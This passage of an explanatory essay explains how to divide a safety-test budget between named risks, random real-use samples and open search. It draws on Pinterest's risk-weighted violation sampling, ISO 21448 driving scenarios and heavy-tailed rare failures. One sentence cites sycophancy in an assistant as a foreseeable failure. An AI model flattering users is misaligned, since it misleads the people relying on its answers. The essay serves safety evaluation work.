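Hindsight makes an omission look more obvious than it was. Suppose engineers can list 1,000 equally plausible dangers and have time to test 50. Whichever danger later causes an accident had only a 5% chance of being among the 50. After the accident, everyone looks at that one danger, and leaving it out seems careless. The other 949 untested dangers get no attention because they haven't caused an accident yet.

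It is fairer to judge these failures by what people knew beforehand. The Tempe failure was quite foreseeable, since operators had met people crossing the road outside crosswalks and Uber had trained them to expect it. Sycophancy was foreseeable too, since OpenAI's staff had discussed it and the company's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it.

The Cruise crash is a less clear case. Few people would have listed a scenario in which another car throws a pedestrian into the taxi's path and the taxi then traps the pedestrian underneath. But a developer could have asked, without predicting that sequence, what the taxi should do after any collision if it had just lost track of a person nearby. Exponent's report, as Koopman quotes it, accepts that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

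## How can a test budget be divided so that unnamed cases are still sampled?

The developer can reserve a fixed share of the tests only for requests drawn at random from real use. The remaining tests can go to known risks and open-ended search. Each part supports a different claim, so the developer has to report the results separately.

Suppose the budget is 10,000 tests for an assistant that receives a million requests a day. The developer has named 12 equally common risks, such as wrong drug doses, that together make up 2% of requests.

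| Part of the budget | Tests | How the developer chooses them | What a clean result supports (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named risks | 6,000 | 500 random real requests for each risk | A failure rate below 0.6% for each risk |
| Real use | 3,000 | Uniformly from all recent requests | An overall failure rate below 0.1% |
| Open search | 1,000 | Testers follow hunches and earlier results | No failure rate |

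Open search cannot be used to estimate a failure rate because nobody knows how likely each request was to be selected. If 1,000 attempts find nothing, the developer can report only that these testers found nothing with this much effort. But open search can still guide the rest of the testing. If a tester discovers that the assistant confuses two drugs with similar names, the developer can add that risk to the list and measure it properly.

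### Cutting the random share to 300

Random tests can seem easy to cut because they usually find the fewest failures. Suppose the developer moves 2,700 of them to the named risks, so that each risk gets 725 tests. If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate for each risk falls from 0.6% to about 0.4%, but the upper limit on the overall rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, or from 1,000 possible failures a day to 10,000.

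The developer is also more likely to miss an unnamed failure region. If the region makes up one request in 1,000, the chance of drawing at least one of its requests falls from 95% to 26%. If it makes up one in 10,000, the chance falls from 26% to 3%.

With fewer random tests, any failure they find is harder to interpret. The developer can combine the named and random tests into one estimate with importance weights, as in defensive importance sampling. A single failure outside the named risks then adds 333 failures a day to the estimate if there are 3,000 random tests, but 3,333 if there are only 300.

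Testing after release can make up some of the loss, although users will already have encountered the failures by then. If the developer grades 300 random answers a day, ten days provide a sample of 3,000, as long as the model and its use stay the same.

### The "everything else" stratum

The developer groups requests that fit none of the named risks into a stratum called "everything else". Every request then belongs to a stratum, and the shares of use add up to 100%. Without this stratum, requests outside the named risks could not be selected.

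Even if every test passes, nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the overall failure rate comes from this stratum:

| Stratum | Requests a day | Clean tests | Failures a day still possible (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named risks | 20,000 | 6,000 | 10 |
| Everything else, with 3,000 random tests | 980,000 | about 2,940 | 1,000 |
| Everything else, with 300 random tests | 980,000 | about 294 | 10,000 |

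The usual standard error would hide this, because it treats a stratum with no observed failures as perfectly reliable.

Neyman allocation has the same weakness when the developer bases it on observed rates. Suppose the named risks fail 1% of the time and everything else has produced no failures. The rule would assign everything else no tests in the next round, so the developer would stop looking for failures there after a run of clean results. If the developer used the upper limit of 0.1% instead of the observed zero, the rule would assign everything else about 94% of the tests, leaving few for the named risks. Fixing the share in advance avoids both extremes.

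### Drawing by risk score at Pinterest

Pinterest's daily measurement of policy violations shows that a sample can favour risky items and still produce sound rates. Dobi and colleagues report that the system has run for over a year, with typical budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area. It works as follows:

1. Give each item its sampling weight, *w*: views times risk score, with the small constant added to the score. If an item has no score yet, use a typical one, such as the day's median.
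2. Draw a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item and calculate −ln(*U*)/*w*. Items with high weights tend to get low results.
3. Keep the items with the lowest results, up to the day's budget. This takes one pass through the data and never selects an item twice.
4. Have a language model label each selected item according to the written policy.
5. Correct for the uneven chances of selection.

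The last step can use the Horvitz–Thompson correction, a standard method for samples in which no item appears twice. If an item has a chance π of being in the sample, it counts 1/π times when it is selected, so on average it counts exactly once. For the violating share of views, the estimate is

Σ *C* *Y*/π ÷ Σ *C*/π,

where *C* is the item's number of views and *Y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

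Suppose a sample contains two items, one with 10,000 views and a 2% chance of selection, and the other with 100 views and a 1% chance. Dividing each item's views by its chance of selection shows that they represent 500,000 and 10,000 views. If only the second item breaks the policy, the estimated share of views on violating items is 10,000/510,000, or about 2%, although half the sampled items are violations. This estimate is slightly biased because it divides one estimated total by another, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. In simulations with the production settings, using a closely related formula for samples that allow repeats, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

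In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. The gain for estimation is probably smaller. In a simulation, the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Achieving the same narrowing without the score would have taken about 3.4 times as many labels. Replacing human reviewers with a language model separately cut costs more than tenfold.

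The simulation also shows what happens when the sample leans too heavily on the score. Dobi and colleagues raised the score to different powers before calculating the weights:

| Power of the risk score | Violations in the sample | Width of the interval (production setting = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | 0.5% | 1.9 |
| 1 (production setting) | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

With the score raised to the fourth power, the sample contained by far the most violations, but the estimate was less precise than if Pinterest had ignored the score. A few rarely drawn items had very large importance weights and largely determined the estimate.

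A less accurate risk score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues badly degraded the score, the interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate remained correct. They did not simulate a new kind of violation that the risk model scores as almost certainly safe. The small constant would keep such items eligible, but in the simulation it was one in a million, while the average score was about 0.2. An item with a score near zero would therefore be about 200,000 times less likely to be drawn than an average item with the same views. Drawing a fixed share of the sample by views alone would protect against missing such items much better than the constant does.

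### What grader errors do to the estimate

Pinterest's correction for uneven sampling does not correct the labels. If the grader recognises a share *r* of violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless items, a true rate θ produces a measured rate of

*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

In the earlier example, where the true rate and *f* are both 0.1%, an *r* of 90% gives a measured rate of about 0.19%. Someone who knows *r* and *f* can calculate the true rate as (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). But if they believe *f* is 0.15%, they get a corrected rate of 0.04%, less than half the true one. Measuring *f* precisely takes many human checks of harmless items, because only one in 1,000 will reveal an error.

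Those checks should use items drawn the same way as the main sample, because the grader may make more mistakes on risky or popular content. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the correction only when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or the grader's bias becomes large enough to be mistaken for a real change.

The same problem affects the developer's 3,000 random tests. With *f* at 0.1%, the grader would wrongly flag three answers on average, so even a perfect assistant would have only a 5% chance of a clean result. A person should therefore check every flagged answer, which takes little work at this scale.

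### Known and unknown driving scenarios

Car makers face the same problem of dividing their tests between named and unnamed dangers. ISO 21448, a standard published by ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, covers dangers that arise although nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, an automatic braking system might mistake a road sign for a car and brake hard. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

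| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers change the vehicle or restrict its use, then test it again | Tests can confirm that the vehicle behaves safely |
| **Unknown** | Developers search for these scenarios and estimate the remaining risk | Nobody can yet tell these apart from the unknown hazardous ones |

When testers find an unknown hazardous scenario, it becomes a known hazardous one, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains, and engineers then try to make it safe. Recommended ways to find these scenarios include exploring real traffic and testing fleets of vehicles over long periods. A restriction such as a lower top speed can also make some unknown scenarios less dangerous before anyone finds them.

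Developers must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the standard's example, an automatic braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose drivers in one country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 such collisions, or one every three million kilometres. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need nine million kilometres without unjustified braking to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the system meets this limit.

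Critics object to several parts of this approach. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard sets no target for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the standard assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before release and that it concentrates on crashes. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, often without a crash.

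The amount of driving required is another obstacle. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce it and found that all had substantial gaps or other shortcomings, and that none could fully replace testing on real roads. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) adds that any change to the software could introduce a new failure, so the testing would have to start again.

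### Why rare surprises may never run out

Searching for unknown scenarios works well if there are few of them and each comes up fairly often. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two vehicles that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. Each drives a billion miles in testing, and engineers repair every failure they see.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
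|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once every 100 million miles | Once every 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | Very long, if the repairs work | 1.01 million miles |

Both vehicles meet about 1,000 surprises in testing, but fixing them barely improves the second. A distribution with so much of its risk spread over very rare events has a heavy tail. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) concludes that with a heavy tail, finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios may cost too much, even if the vehicle handles every known one.

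The Good–Turing estimate would distinguish between the two vehicles, because the first would have almost no kinds of surprise seen exactly once and the second would have about 990. The estimate for the second would be one new kind every 1.01 million miles, a clear sign that testing has hardly reduced the risk.

Koopman presents the heavy tail as a possibility rather than a measured fact. The example also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. If each repair removed 50 related kinds, the second vehicle's distance between surprises would rise to about 1.65 million miles. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from observed events would help, but argues that vehicles must also recognise when they are in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe in it.

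### Returning failures to the test set

If testing can't find every danger before release, developers have to learn from what happens afterwards. The 2022 version of ISO 21448 added a section on monitoring vehicles in use. Koopman and Wagner say developers should investigate near misses as well as crashes, and should not excuse weak testing before release by promising later updates.

A developer who finds a failure after release could add it to the tests as follows:

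1. Keep the original case as a permanent test to catch the failure if it returns, but leave it out of any estimate of the failure rate.
2. Write variations that cover the wider failure region, and hide some of them from the engineers making the repair.
3. Estimate how common the situation is in recent use.
4. Make it a named risk with its own tests, and remove it from "everything else" so that the shares still add up to 100%.
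5. Draw new random requests to test the repaired system.

The developer could rerun the old random requests on the new model, which is much easier than repeating a billion miles of driving. But those requests are no longer a fair test if anyone has used them to train or adjust the model. Koopman and Wagner warn that safety tests can end up in training data by mistake.

Tests should also change as use changes. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* proposes a loop that updates both the use distribution and the test distribution with data pooled from many autonomous vehicles. For an assistant, replaying recent conversations, as in Deployment Simulation, keeps the random part of the budget up to date.

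A test set built only from past failures drifts from real use because reported failures are not a random sample. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms, and that some users don't report content they were looking for. Repairs add to the drift because the set fills with problems engineers have already worked on. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center points out that after a model is trained to fix known failures, users may still try inputs nobody considered and discover new catastrophic failures.

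Suppose a test set begins with 1,000 random requests and gains 100 past failures a month. After two years it contains 2,400 past failures, or 71% of the set, although similar requests make up only 2% of use. An update then halves the failure rate on those requests but makes the assistant worse at everything else:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on requests like past failures | 10% | 5% |
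| Failure rate on everything else | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate on the test set | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| Failures a day in real use | 2,980 | 5,900 |

On the test set, the assistant appears almost twice as reliable after the update, but users encounter almost twice as many failures. A fresh random sample of 3,000 requests would contain about nine failures before the update and 18 after it, which is enough to raise suspicion but not to prove that the assistant is worse. A sample of 300 would contain about one failure before and two after, too few to suggest a change.
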